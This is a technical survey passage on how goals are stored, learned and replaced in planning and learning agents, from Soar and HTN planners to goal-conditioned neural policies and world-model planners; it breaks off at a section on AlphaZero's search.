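4. Chunking works backwards from this preference through the rules that led to it. If a rule relied on a fact in the original state, such as the goal or the fact that B has nothing on top of it, that fact becomes a condition of the new rule. If it relied on something that existed only in the substate, such as the imagined arrangement, chunking continues back to whichever rule produced it.
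5. Chunking replaces particular objects with variables where the reasoning would also have worked for other objects. It then adds the finished rule to Soar's long-term memory.

The next time this situation arises, the new rule fires immediately. There is no tie, so Soar doesn't create a substate or plan.

If someone puts both blocks back on the table and changes the goal to "B on A", the result depends on the learned rule's conditions. The table listing these conditions omits the requirement that both blocks be clear.

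| Learned rule | What happens with the goal "B on A" |
|---|---|
| If the goal is "x on y" and the agent can move x onto y, prefer that move | The rule fires and the agent correctly moves B onto A |
| If the goal is "A on B" and the agent can move A onto B, prefer that move | The rule does not fire, so the agent plans again and finds the right move |
| If the agent can move A onto B, prefer that move | The rule fires and the agent moves A onto B, as the old goal required |

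The rule with variables takes the new goal as an input, as the heuristic |n − t| does. The rule that mentions only "A on B" adds some time but does no harm.

The learned rule that doesn't mention the goal stops the agent from ever reaching its new goal, "B on A". After the agent puts A on B, its only legal move is to put A back on the table. Both blocks are then clear, so the learned rule fires again and the agent repeats these two moves forever. It still has all the rules it needs to plan for "B on A", and they would find the answer almost at once. But Soar plans only when it reaches an impasse, and the learned rule prevents the impasse. Practice has moved the goal from a working-memory entry, which anyone can edit, into a rule that doesn't depend on that entry.

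### When the learned rule leaves out the goal

Chunking aims to produce the most general rule that would always give the same result as the original reasoning. Recent versions of Soar are much better at generalising. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the official Soar manual, compares two versions of an arithmetic agent. The one running under Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules, most tied to particular numbers, while the one running under Soar 9.6 needed only eight. Agents that learn general rules should adapt well to new goals, provided the rules include the goal among their conditions.

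They can omit it for several reasons. For example, if the programmer built "A on B" into a rule, as in the manual's block-stacking program, there is no goal entry for chunking to include.

The goal can also be missing from a learned rule because chunking normally ignores the preferences that guided choices within the substate. Suppose the agent uses its goal only to decide which move to examine first, and another rule then recommends whichever move the agent examined. The recommendation depends on the goal, but the learned rule won't include the goal. Soar's designers traditionally assumed that such preferences make planning faster without affecting whether its result is correct. The Soar manual acknowledges that this isn't true of every agent, and users can turn on a setting that makes chunking include the relevant preferences.

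Goals can also come from long-term memory. Laird lists long-term goals among the things an agent can keep in semantic memory, its store of general facts. If the agent retrieves a goal from semantic memory directly into a substate, chunking treats the goal as temporary information and leaves it out of the new rule.

Some programmers use this effect deliberately. If a rule learned from an instruction worked only while the instruction was in working memory, someone would have to repeat the instruction every time. The Soar manual therefore suggests storing the instruction in long-term memory and retrieving it in the substate. The learned rule then works without the instruction, so deleting or replacing the instruction later will not change the rule. The manual warns that such rules can easily become too general, and advises programmers to make them depend on the relevant features of the situation.

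An editor can check for this problem by disabling the learned rules and letting the agent plan again with the new goal. If the agent chooses differently than it did with the rules on, at least one of them was still based on the old goal. Soar's rules are readable, so the editor can find that rule and delete it. Many agents don't have this problem because chunking is off by default. Learned rules for carrying out an action, such as gripping and lifting a block, may remain useful under the new goal.

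ACT-R learns rules more gradually. When two rules fire in sequence, it can combine them into one that includes any fact the first rule retrieved for the second. In the counting model, a combined rule could go straight from 2 to 3 without looking up what follows 2. The combined rule could still check the goal buffer, so changing the end value would still work. But if the first rule had retrieved an instruction, the combined rule could have that instruction built in.

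A Soar rule takes effect after the agent has learned it once. ACT-R gives a new rule a low utility, a number that affects how likely the rule is to be selected, and raises it each time the model learns the same rule again. An old goal would therefore be easier to replace early in an ACT-R model's training, while the model still selects the original rules. Laird reports that researchers had to add a similar need for repetition to Soar to model human learning closely.

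Both architectures also learn from reward, and this learning too can preserve an old goal. ACT-R adjusts the utilities of its rules, and Soar can learn numerical preferences that estimate how much future reward an operator will bring. Often a rule creates the reward, for example when a robot picks up an object. If that rule doesn't check the goal in working memory, it will keep creating the same reward after the goal is replaced. Replacing the goal also doesn't reset the numbers the agent has already learned. Soar uses these numbers when its other preferences don't settle a choice, so after a change of goal they could settle a tie that would otherwise have made the agent stop and plan.

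## Task hierarchies and belief-desire-intention agents: goals dissolved into procedures

Soar's chunking can turn a goal in working memory into a rule that no longer mentions it. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, programmers do something similar by hand before the planner runs. The user gives the planner a task, such as "travel to the airport", and the planner looks up ways to carry it out. It doesn't need a description of the state the task should bring about.

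Georgievski and Aiello (2015), in *HTN planning*, a survey of the field, define an HTN problem as

P = (Q, O, M, tn₀, s₀)

Q is the set of predicates for describing the world, O the operators and s₀ the initial state, much as in STRIPS. tn₀ is the initial task network, which lists the tasks to carry out and any constraints on them, such as their order. Some tasks are primitive, and a single operator carries out each one. The others are compound, and the planner breaks them up using M, the set of methods. A method pairs a compound task with a network of smaller tasks. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain, and the result is a solution if the agent can execute it from s₀. This definition has no goal formula, unlike that of a classical problem, (D, s₀, G).

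Suppose the compound task travel(x, y) has two methods:

- **By taxi**, if the distance is under 50 miles: call a taxi at x, ride to y, pay the driver.
- **By air**, if the distance is over 100 miles: buy a ticket, travel from x to the nearest airport, fly, travel from the other airport to y.

If the task is to travel from a house in Chicago to a hotel in Denver, only the air method applies. It contains two shorter journeys, and the planner uses the taxi method to break down each one. The finished plan has eight steps. If someone replaces the Denver hotel with one in Boston, the same methods produce a plan for Boston because, like the rules in ACT-R's counting model, they contain variables.

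Suppose the new destination is 70 miles away. Neither method applies, so the planner reports failure. It still has operators for calling and riding a taxi, and STRIPS could have combined them into a plan, but an HTN planner uses an operator only where a method includes it. Users also can't request a goal such as "at home, with the car at the garage" unless a programmer has created a task for it and written its methods.

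Shivashankar and colleagues say that a task's meaning in this kind of planner depends entirely on which methods match it. In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe compound tasks in standard HTN planning as "just names". If someone added a ride back to the starting point at the end of the taxi method, the planner would return a round trip and treat "travel to the hotel" as done. So someone changing the goal from outside can choose a different existing task or change the task's arguments, but any other new goal requires new methods.

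### How a joint goal gets lost

The gap between tasks and outcomes causes trouble when programmers translate a classical goal into tasks. Shivashankar and colleagues describe a common mistake in which the programmer translates the joint goal "g₁ and g₂" into two tasks, "achieve g₁" and then "achieve g₂". The plan for the second task may undo g₁.

For example, blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The method for putting one block on another first clears both blocks and then makes the move. The planner completes the task "achieve A on B" first. For "achieve B on C", it has to clear B, so it puts A back on the table and then moves B onto C. Both tasks are complete, but A is on the table. Reversing the tasks would fix this example, but the programmer has to notice the problem first.

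An influential version of HTN planning by Erol, Hendler and Nau does allow tasks of the form achieve(goal), which require the goal to hold afterwards. This requirement would reject the faulty plan above, but it would not help the planner find a plan for an unfamiliar goal, because the planner still has to build every plan from methods. Shivashankar and colleagues add that the requirement is inefficient in practice, since the planner may have to go back and revise its choices many times.

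A translation error had public consequences at the 2000 International Planning Competition. Bacchus (2000), who organised the competition, explains in *The Role of Logic in Planning* that every problem's goal was a conjunction of facts. Planners in one track received only the available actions, while teams in the other could add hand-written knowledge about each domain. SHOP, an HTN planner from the University of Maryland, competed in the second track, so its developers had to express the competition's problems as tasks and methods.

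The organisers disqualified SHOP because it produced plans that did not solve the competition's problems. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*, attribute this to an error SHOP's developers made when writing their version of one domain. They do not say whether it was the joint-goal mistake. SHOP is sound only with respect to its methods, so it could not detect that following them led to the wrong outcome. A classical planner would have compared the final state with the goal formula.

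Georgievski and Aiello report that the disqualification also led to a dispute about whether giving a planner so much knowledge was cheating. The knowledge does make planning faster. *SHOP2* (2011), the paper describing SHOP's successor, reports that the system won one of the top four awards at the 2002 competition.

### Agents that treat goals as triggers

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents use ready-made procedures in much the same way, but they act while the world is changing. The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. An agent has beliefs about its situation, desires for certain states of affairs, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing.

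In many BDI programs, a goal is an event, such as "find food", with no separate description of what the agent desires. Each plan in the agent's library names the event that triggers it. When the event occurs, the agent collects the matching plans, discards those whose conditions do not hold, and runs one of the rest. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues object in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents* that this merges ends with means, because committing to a goal becomes the same as executing a plan.

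In 2002, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, set out what such agents lose. They distinguish a declarative goal, which describes the state sought, from a procedural goal, which is a set of procedures to execute. An agent with only procedural goals cannot check three things:

- **Whether it has achieved its goal.** It knows that a plan has finished, but not whether the plan had the intended result.
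- **Whether the goal is impossible.** A failed plan might mean that no plan can work, or only that the agent should try another one.
- **Whether two goals conflict.** Without knowing what each goal requires, the agent cannot tell that achieving one would prevent the other.

BDI theory requires an agent to drop a goal once it is achieved or becomes impossible. Winikoff and colleagues saw a gap between this theory and the programs that implement BDI agents.

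But Winikoff and colleagues also thought there were good reasons for the procedural design. Developers intended these systems for rapidly changing environments, where conditions may change before an agent finishes a long deliberation. A robot that already has a procedure for avoiding an approaching vehicle can start moving at once. Procedures also keep an agent from adopting goals it has no means of achieving. An agent could store "it is not raining" as a declarative goal, but it presumably has no plan for stopping the rain. The researchers therefore wanted to keep the procedures and add declarative goals to them.

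### The hungry cat

Their construct is Goal(s, P, f), where s is the state sought, P is a set of plans for reaching it, and f is a condition under which the agent should give up. An agent executes it as follows:

1. If s or f already holds, the agent does nothing. The goal has succeeded in the first case and failed in the second.
2. Otherwise, the agent runs a plan from P while watching for s and f. If either becomes true, it abandons the plan.
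3. If the plan ends and neither condition holds, the agent starts again with P, even if every step of the plan went as expected.

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by jumping onto a chair and then onto the table. Once the cat is on the chair, someone moves the chair, and the table is now out of reach. The cat makes a new plan to jump to a shelf, walk along it and jump down to the table. On the shelf it finds other food, so it abandons the rest of the plan and eats there.

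In the notation, this is Goal(at food, find food, no food). The cat still had its goal after the first plan failed, so it tried again. It stopped partway through the second plan because s, "at food", had become true. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have reached the table as planned and found nothing there. An agent that treats its goal as a trigger could then stop and count the plan as a success, but this cat would keep looking.

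### Changing s and leaving P

Goal(s, P, f) seems to provide a goal slot, since s is a separate formula for what the agent is trying to bring about. Suppose an outsider replaces "at food" with "at the basket" and leaves P and f alone. Winikoff and colleagues do not discuss this edit, but their execution rules determine the result.

The cat looks for food, plans a path to it and jumps onto the table. It isn't at the basket, and there is still food, so neither s nor f holds, and the cat repeats the food-finding plan indefinitely. If its route to the food passes the basket, it stops there and the goal succeeds by luck. If somebody takes all the food away, f becomes true and the cat gives up on reaching the basket, although the basket is still there.

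Changing s therefore changes when the agent stops, but P still determines where it goes, much as the old heuristic did on the seven squares. A* still reached its new goal eventually, but the cat may never reach its new goal because it has only the plans in P.

A complete edit is possible in this case because the plans are readable. Winikoff and colleagues include the cat's full program. Its food-finding plan always looks up where the food is and passes that location to path-planning rules that accept any start and destination. An editor has to replace food with the basket in s, in f and in the line that looks up the location, but doesn't have to change the path-planning rules. Even then, the rules construct paths of at most three jumps, so the cat couldn't reach a basket four jumps away.

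An agent could avoid this problem by working out new plans from the success condition s. Winikoff and colleagues list this as future work, for cases in which the plans in P fail. In PRACTIONIST, an agent framework described by Morreale and colleagues, a goal consists only of a success condition and a condition for whether the goal is possible. Plans are separate, and the agent can select one from its library or generate a new one. If an agent generates its plans, someone who changes the success condition would not also have to replace an old P.

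Declarative goals also let an agent check for conflicts, which can make a goal harder to replace. Suppose the cat wants both to eat and to scratch the table, and there is food on the table and on the shelf. The two goals are compatible if the cat eats at the table, but not if it goes to the shelf. Winikoff and colleagues propose to detect such cases by listing the subgoals involved in every way of pursuing a goal, and those involved in only some. If two goals conflict on subgoals that neither can avoid, the agent has to choose between them.

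A PRACTIONIST agent uses stored preferences to choose between inconsistent goals. When a new goal is inconsistent with goals the agent is already pursuing, the agent adopts the new goal only if it prefers it to the existing ones, which it then drops. If an outsider adds a goal without changing these preferences, the agent may never act on it.

### Hierarchies of goals

Shivashankar and colleagues, including one of SHOP's developers, set out to keep the hierarchy of an HTN planner while restoring the classical meaning of goals. In their hierarchical goal networks (HGNs), a method breaks a goal into subgoals, each a formula describing a state. One method for moving a crate between cities has three subgoals: the crate is at the first city's airport, then at the second city's airport, then at its destination.

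The last subgoal of a method also serves as its postcondition, the result it should produce. A method is relevant to a goal if its postcondition includes at least one of the goal's facts and contradicts none of them. The same test applies to the effects of an action. The planner can therefore find relevant methods by comparing formulas, as STRIPS does with operators, so the programmer doesn't have to label each method with the name of a task.

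Their planner, GDP (Goal Decomposition Planner), keeps a stack of goals that initially contains only the user's goal. It repeats these steps:

1. If the stack is empty, return the plan.
2. Look at the goal on top. If it holds in the current state, remove it and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, list every action and method that is relevant to this goal and applicable in the current state. If there are none, this line of search has failed.
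4. Choose one. If it is an action, add it to the plan and update the state. If it is a method, put its subgoals on top of the stack.

GDP leaves the original goal on the stack while it works on the subgoals. Suppose it makes the same bad start with the three blocks and puts A on B. The joint goal does not hold yet, so GDP chooses a method for getting B onto C, which requires B to be clear. It puts A back on the table and B on C, which completes the subgoals. The joint goal is now back on top of the stack, but it still doesn't hold because A is on the table. GDP then puts A on B, which achieves the goal with two wasted moves.

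Shivashankar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Under their soundness theorem, every solution to an HGN problem also solves the classical problem with the same actions, initial state and goal. Even if the methods are badly written, or were written for another purpose, any plan that GDP returns will achieve the goal formula. An editor who replaces that formula gets the same guarantee as with STRIPS. If SHOP's developers had made their mistake in HGN methods, the planner might have failed to find a plan, but it could not have returned one that didn't achieve the goal.

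A second theorem limits what an outsider can infer from finding a goal formula. HGNs can express everything that HTNs with fully ordered subtasks can, and the proof works by translating these HTNs into HGNs. For each task, the translation creates an artificial fact meaning "this task is finished" and makes that fact the goal. The resulting HGN has a goal formula in the usual place, but the formula describes nothing outside the planner. The methods still determine what counts as finishing the task, so replacing the formula only selects another task.

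### What the repair costs

Since the procedural design exists largely for speed, Shivashankar and colleagues tested whether restoring the goals would make planning slower. They compared GDP with SHOP2 and FF in five domains, with a two-hour limit per problem. They tried to give GDP and SHOP2 equivalent knowledge, but gave FF no methods. They measured the size of each domain model (the hand-written description of a domain) in Lisp symbols.

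| Domain | GDP model | SHOP2 model | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 239 | 342 | GDP and SHOP2 similar; FF nearly 100 times slower than SHOP2 with 60 packages |
| Blocks World | 171 | 268 | GDP and SHOP2 nearly identical; FF failed above 20 blocks |
| Depots | 360 | 1,279 | GDP and SHOP2 similar; FF failed above 24 crates |
| Towers of Hanoi | 311 | 162 | Similar speeds up to 12 rings; FF's plans much longer |
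| 3-City Routing | 39 | 87 | GDP and SHOP2 failed above 10 locations per city; FF managed 60 |
| Total | 1,120 | 2,138 | |

GDP performed about as well as SHOP2 with models about half the size overall. Most of that reduction in size came from Depots, a domain that combines transporting crates with stacking them. Without Depots, the GDP models total 760 symbols and the SHOP2 models 859. The SHOP2 models for Logistics, Blocks World and Depots came with the planner, while Shivashankar and colleagues wrote the GDP models, so some of the difference may reflect how concisely each team wrote. The evidence that GDP is no slower than SHOP2 is more consistent across the domains.

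The paper gives three reasons why GDP's models are smaller than SHOP2's. SHOP2 can't use a method that would achieve the desired result unless someone has labelled it for the current task. It also needs extra methods for joint goals, with checks that one part does not undo another. And it needs a separate method for when there is nothing left to do, whereas GDP checks whether the goal already holds. Towers of Hanoi was the exception because GDP needed two artificial actions to control when it could move a ring.

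Shivashankar and colleagues also shuffled the order of the methods. SHOP2 then solved none of the problems, while GDP performed exactly as before. This is weak evidence that GDP is robust in general, because at most one of its methods was ever applicable at a time. The researchers expect GDP to do badly with shuffled methods in domains where several apply at once.

In that situation, a version of GDP called GDP-h can use a heuristic to decide what to try first. Because GDP's subgoals are formulas, GDP-h can estimate the distance to them with a simplified form of FF's calculation. The heuristic helped most in 3-City Routing, where the single method gave very little guidance. GDP-h quickly solved every problem there, with up to 100 locations per city, and found nearly the shortest routes.

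GDP still depends on its methods to find a plan at all. Suppose someone gives it the goal of having a crate at a warehouse, but no methods for transport. Unloading the crate there would achieve the goal, but the truck has to get there first. Driving the truck isn't relevant to the goal by GDP's definition, because driving alone doesn't put the crate at the warehouse. GDP finds no relevant action it can take and fails, although it has all the necessary actions.

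The group's next planner, GoDeL, continues where GDP would stop. It looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every solution, and takes as subgoals the ones it has methods for. If this doesn't produce a plan either, it tries any action that is possible in the current state. GoDeL can therefore work with an incomplete set of methods, or with none.

Shivashankar and colleagues tested GoDeL on Depots problems with up to 80 packages. With a complete set of methods it solved all of them, and with a moderate set it failed only at the largest size. With a single method, for stacking blocks, it solved none with more than 32 packages. LAMA, a leading planner that used no methods, solved none with more than 16. If an outsider gives GoDeL a goal its methods don't cover, it will probably be slower and fail on larger problems, but the old methods cannot make it return a plan for the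 wrong goal.

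## Learned planners built with a goal input

The programs described so far hold their goals in symbols that a programmer can read. Designers can also give a neural network an input for the goal and train it on many different goals. Nobody has to search for the goal in such a network, because the designers know which numbers hold it. It is less certain what the network will do when given a goal that wasn't in its training.

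### Policies that take a goal as input

An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in the current state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g, such as target coordinates or an encoded picture of the desired scene. If the target changes from one training problem to the next, a network that ignores the target loses reward. In the seven squares example, training would therefore favour |n − t| over 7 − n.

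Training on many goals takes less data when failed attempts at one goal are reused as successful attempts at another. If a robot arm tries to reach point A and ends up at point B, the recording can be relabelled as an example of how to reach B. Researchers call this hindsight experience replay. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, used 148 screen positions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man as possible goals. A standard goal-conditioned learner failed completely until they added relabelling.

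*INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train a network that turns a picture of the goal directly into actions. Recordings are cut into short clips, the last frame of each clip is treated as the goal, and the network is trained to reproduce the actions that led there. On four simulated control tasks, the network reached its goal in 95.6 per cent of episodes and needed 4 to 5 milliseconds to plan. A search through 9,000 candidate plans took 1,650 milliseconds and succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time. But all the training goals came from recordings, so the result is little evidence of how the network would handle goals unlike those.

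According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a goal-conditioned policy should handle unseen goals better than a policy that imitates an expert pursuing a single reward. It may still handle them badly. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) tested policies on five simulated manipulation tasks, with goals outside the range of the demonstrations. Their own method succeeded in 79 per cent of these trials, 2.63 times the rate of an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, which therefore succeeded in about 30 per cent.

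One method retrieves a similar situation from the demonstrations and predicts how the actions should change, given the difference between that situation and the new one. This widens the range of usable goals, but the range is still limited because the theory behind the method requires the training data to cover differences of that kind. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) describes a network that generates a new policy for each goal, and reports that unfamiliar goals can make those policies erratic.

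A change of target can also come too late to have much effect on the plan. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested robot models trained on demonstrations with stationary objects by moving the object partway through the task. At the start, one model's planned grasp moved 0.885 centimetres on average for every centimetre the object moved. After 48 actions it moved only 0.063 centimetres, so the model kept planning to grasp at roughly the old position.

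This happens because the demonstrations all begin from about the same posture, so that posture is paired with many different targets. Each later posture appears only with the target the robot was already approaching, so later in a task the posture alone is enough to predict the next action. Park and colleagues changed the object's location, not the goal, but a new goal written into the slot halfway through a task could fail for the same reason. They got better results by having the model plan from the starting posture, with the object drawn in at its predicted position, and then joining that plan to the robot's actual movement.

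### Managers and workers

In a manager-and-worker hierarchy, one network supplies the goal for another. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this arrangement in 1993 under the name feudal reinforcement learning. In 2017, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind built a neural version called FeUdal Networks. Symbolic hierarchies pass down task names or formulas, but here the manager passes down a vector:

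1. The manager encodes the game screen as a vector, and outputs a direction in which that vector should change over the next few steps.
2. The worker receives this direction and chooses the individual actions.
3. The worker earns a reward when the encoded screen moves in the requested direction.
4. The manager learns from the game's score which directions are worth requesting.

An outsider could overwrite the manager's vector. Vezhnevets and colleagues did something close to this in Seaquest, a submarine game, by giving the worker a fixed vector for a stretch of play. Different vectors kept the submarine in different parts of the screen.

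Writing a vector for a chosen outcome is harder, because the manager learned the space of directions during training. To make the submarine surface, an outsider could encode one screen from before it surfaces and one from after, then subtract the first encoding from the second. Researchers find steering vectors in a similar way. The outsider would also have to overwrite the vector at every step, because the manager sends a new one each time.

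The worker may also keep some of the old goal. Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the game's reward from the lower levels, so that a worker would learn only to carry out the goals it was given. Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained the worker on the game's reward, so its weights may still steer it towards a high score whatever goal vector it receives.

Later designs made the goal vector easier to set from outside. In HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, the manager specifies changes in physical quantities such as the robot's position and joint angles. An outsider can therefore specify "two metres forward" without decoding the vector, though the worker was trained only on the kinds of change that its manager specified.

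### Turning a reward into a code

Some goals cannot be expressed as a target position or a picture. Touati and Ollivier point out that a policy trained to reach single targets cannot later accept a goal such as "reach the nearer of these two places" or "get there without entering this area". They designed forward-backward representations to accept any goal that can be described by a reward function r(s), the reward for being in state s.

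The training uses no rewards. The system explores its environment and learns two functions, F and B, which together predict where it will spend its time:

F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ≈ future time in s′, after taking action a in state s and then following policy z

The prediction gives later visits to s′ less weight and is relative to how often s′ occurs in the training data. B(s′) describes the destination s′ with d numbers. The code z, also d numbers, selects one policy from a large family, and F describes where that policy leads.

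The expected future reward is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. Since F does not depend on s′, it can come outside the sum, which leaves F(s, a, z)ᵀE[r(s′)B(s′)]. The average E runs over states in the training data. To use a new reward function, someone therefore computes

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

and the policy for z takes whichever action has the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Training covers many random values of z, so this policy already exists when the reward arrives, and the system needs no further learning or search.

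For a single target state g, the code z is B(g). On the seven squares, replacing B(7) with B(1) changes both the goal and the guidance, because F takes z as an input. Touati and Ollivier also combined codes, using B(g₀) + B(g₁) to reach the nearer of two targets and subtracting a multiple of B for each place to avoid. They show that the resulting policies complete both kinds of task.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a real humanoid robot, using one policy that accepts rewards, poses and recorded motions, each encoded as a code z. When the code for a difficult pose works badly, they leave the network unchanged and search for a better z by trying different values in a simulator. But changing z does not replace everything the robot pursues, because training also rewarded human-like movement and penalised things like straining the joints for every z, and these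 preferences stay in the weights.

### Rewards that the code cannot carry

A code of d numbers loses some information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and they expect small codes to blur local detail. With d = 25, their agent in a small maze often stopped next to its goal, and a longer code gave a much sharper picture of where the reward was. A reward in a place the training data never covered adds nothing to z, however large the reward is.

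*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that forward-backward representations "can in theory represent any reward function". In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, which is infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With any shorter representation, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

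Training can fail even when the code is long enough. F and the policies depend on each other, so each keeps changing while the other adapts. Zheng and colleagues found that the standard method had not converged after 100,000 training steps in a world with only three states and three actions. Their simpler version learns from one fixed policy and converged within 40,000 steps. It scored 24 per cent higher on average across ten benchmark domains, although it did worse than the original in two. However, it makes only one step of improvement on the fixed policy, which may not be enough to find the best behaviour for a new reward.

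Other goals, such as spending equal time in every room, are not rewards for being in particular states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Exact representations exist for every reward function in that example, but they may still miss this policy.

### Searching for a picture of the goal

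Forward-backward methods do their planning during training. Other systems learn a world model and search through it each time they act. MuZero does this with values learned for winning, but the planners here take a picture of the goal. An encoder E turns both the current image and the goal image g into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the vector that will result from a sequence of actions u. The planner looks for the sequence that minimises

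J(u) = ‖P(E(current image), u) − E(g)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted final vector and the encoded goal. LeWorldModel, the system in most of the experiments below, typically searches as follows:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences and compute J for each.
2. Keep the 30 with the lowest scores.
3. Draw 300 new sequences similar to those 30, and repeat for 30 rounds.
4. Carry out the resulting plan or its first part, look at the scene again and start over.

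Anyone can change the goal by supplying a different picture, but the planner cannot distinguish between goal scenes that the encoder maps to the same vector. The planner also lacks a separate goal test like the one in A*. It uses J both to guide the search and to represent the goal, so nothing corrects the search when J is misleading.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved in September 2026 that this scoring can freeze a planner whose predictions are perfect. In their example, the state moves along the curve (s, s²) and the goal is at s = 2, the point (2, 4). Each action increases s by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The squared distance to the goal is

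D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1 the distance is 18. Five full steps would take the planner to s = −0.375, where the distance is about 20.5, and every smaller move also increases it, so the planner stays at s = −1 forever. The curve has to dip before it climbs to the goal, and the planner would need to look eleven actions ahead from s = −1 to find a point with a smaller distance. Its predictions are already exact, so the failure does not come from prediction error.

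If the planner instead aims at a series of nearby points along the curve, it reaches the goal. Liu and colleagues applied this idea to actual world models. Their method searches the recorded training trajectories for a stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal, then uses the frame five steps into that stretch as the next target. The method supplies these targets from outside the planner and leaves the encoder, the predictor and the search unchanged.

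On four simulated tasks with distant goals, average success rose from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent. Two rounds of search with a nearby target beat thirty rounds with the final goal on every task. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, all 89 successful runs moved away from the goal at some point. Of the 125 failures with the final goal, 100 had stalled.

The method depends on having a recording of a suitable route. Replaying the actions from the closest recording succeeded 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that the recordings already contained routes to most of the test goals. For a goal unlike anything in the recordings, the method might have no useful nearby target to retrieve.

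Changing the scoring rule is another way to fix the problem. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured how well distance between encoded images matches real distance in TwoRoom, an environment with two rooms joined by a door. The encoded distance stopped rising at a real distance of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score. A simple probe could recover the agent's position almost perfectly from the same vectors, so they contained position information that the scoring rule did not use.

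Singh kept the trained model but scored plans by the distance between decoded positions, which raised success on goals 100 steps away from 26 to 88 per cent. Scoring plans with a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two images were raised it to 98 per cent, because the network's estimates were higher for places on the other side of the wall. On the original LeWorldModel weights, however, planning succeeded 70 per cent of the time with decoded positions and only 34 per cent with the learned estimate, partly because that model's predicted vectors differed more from real ones. These results come from 50 test episodes per condition in one simple environment, but they show how much the success of a goal input can depend on the rule used to compare states with the goal.

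### When more planning hurts

On the seven squares, A* with the old heuristic still reached the new goal if it searched long enough. But more search does not reliably help a planner whose score is wrong, because it may just find plans that exploit the error.

In October 2026, Chen's *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* tested a small network that improves a plan through repeated updates. Chen replayed the same ten opening actions in 16 PushT runs, then gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 updates. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 runs respectively. In one case, four updates produced a plan that scored 19.7 and succeeded, while eight updates produced a plan that scored 10.3, supposedly much better, and failed.

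This is thin evidence for a general rule. Both lost successes came from one of eight scenes, and Chen could not tell whether the predictor, the distance measure or a later decision caused them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give broader evidence in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* that extra search often adds little. They compared full searches with smaller ones for five planners on up to four tasks, and the smaller searches usually did about as well. In one case, cutting the search to 3.3 per cent of its full size raised the success rate from 85 to 100 per cent. In another, a smaller search lowered the success rate from 95 to 89 per cent. The benefit of more search varies with the model and the task, so someone who supplies a new goal cannot assume that a longer search will make up for a poor score.

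### States that resemble the goal

A policy can follow a misleading resemblance without doing any search. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (October 2025) studied an agent that trains on a single goal and receives no external reward. The agent learns a vector ψ(s) for each state and chooses actions that it estimates will lead to the goal. They prove that, under an assumption about how training aligns these vectors, the agent maximises ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), the similarity between the state's vector and the goal's, over the states it passes through.

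Early in training, almost every state resembles the goal. States that the agent visits without finding the goal become less similar to it, which sends the agent somewhere new. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it. The agent explores well this way, but while exploring it is drawn to states that merely resemble the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent went to the nearest region of states with high similarity to the goal, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal itself.

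They then changed the vector for a patch of floor in one room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even on runs that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, −ψ(g), the agent avoided it and found other routes.

Neither edit changed the goal input. In the warehouse example, the patch would be closer to a false belief about where the red box is than to a request for a blue one. But the agent moved as though it had a new goal, because it recognises the goal only by this resemblance. A designer can guarantee a place to write the goal, but which new goals the system can reach still depends on the encoder, the scoring rule and the goals it trained on.

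## Chess engines and MuZero: search guided by values learned for winning

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, have no input for a goal. Their search procedure is hand-written and easy to separate from the rest of the program. Neural networks trained to win supply the estimates that guide the search. An outsider could point the search at a different objective with a few lines of code, but the estimates would still be based on winning.

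*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. For each position s, its network outputs a policy P(s, a), which gives a probability for each move a, and a value v(s), which estimates the result of the game, where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is +1. Training adjusts v towards the results of games, and P towards the moves that the search tried most often.

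### One step of the search

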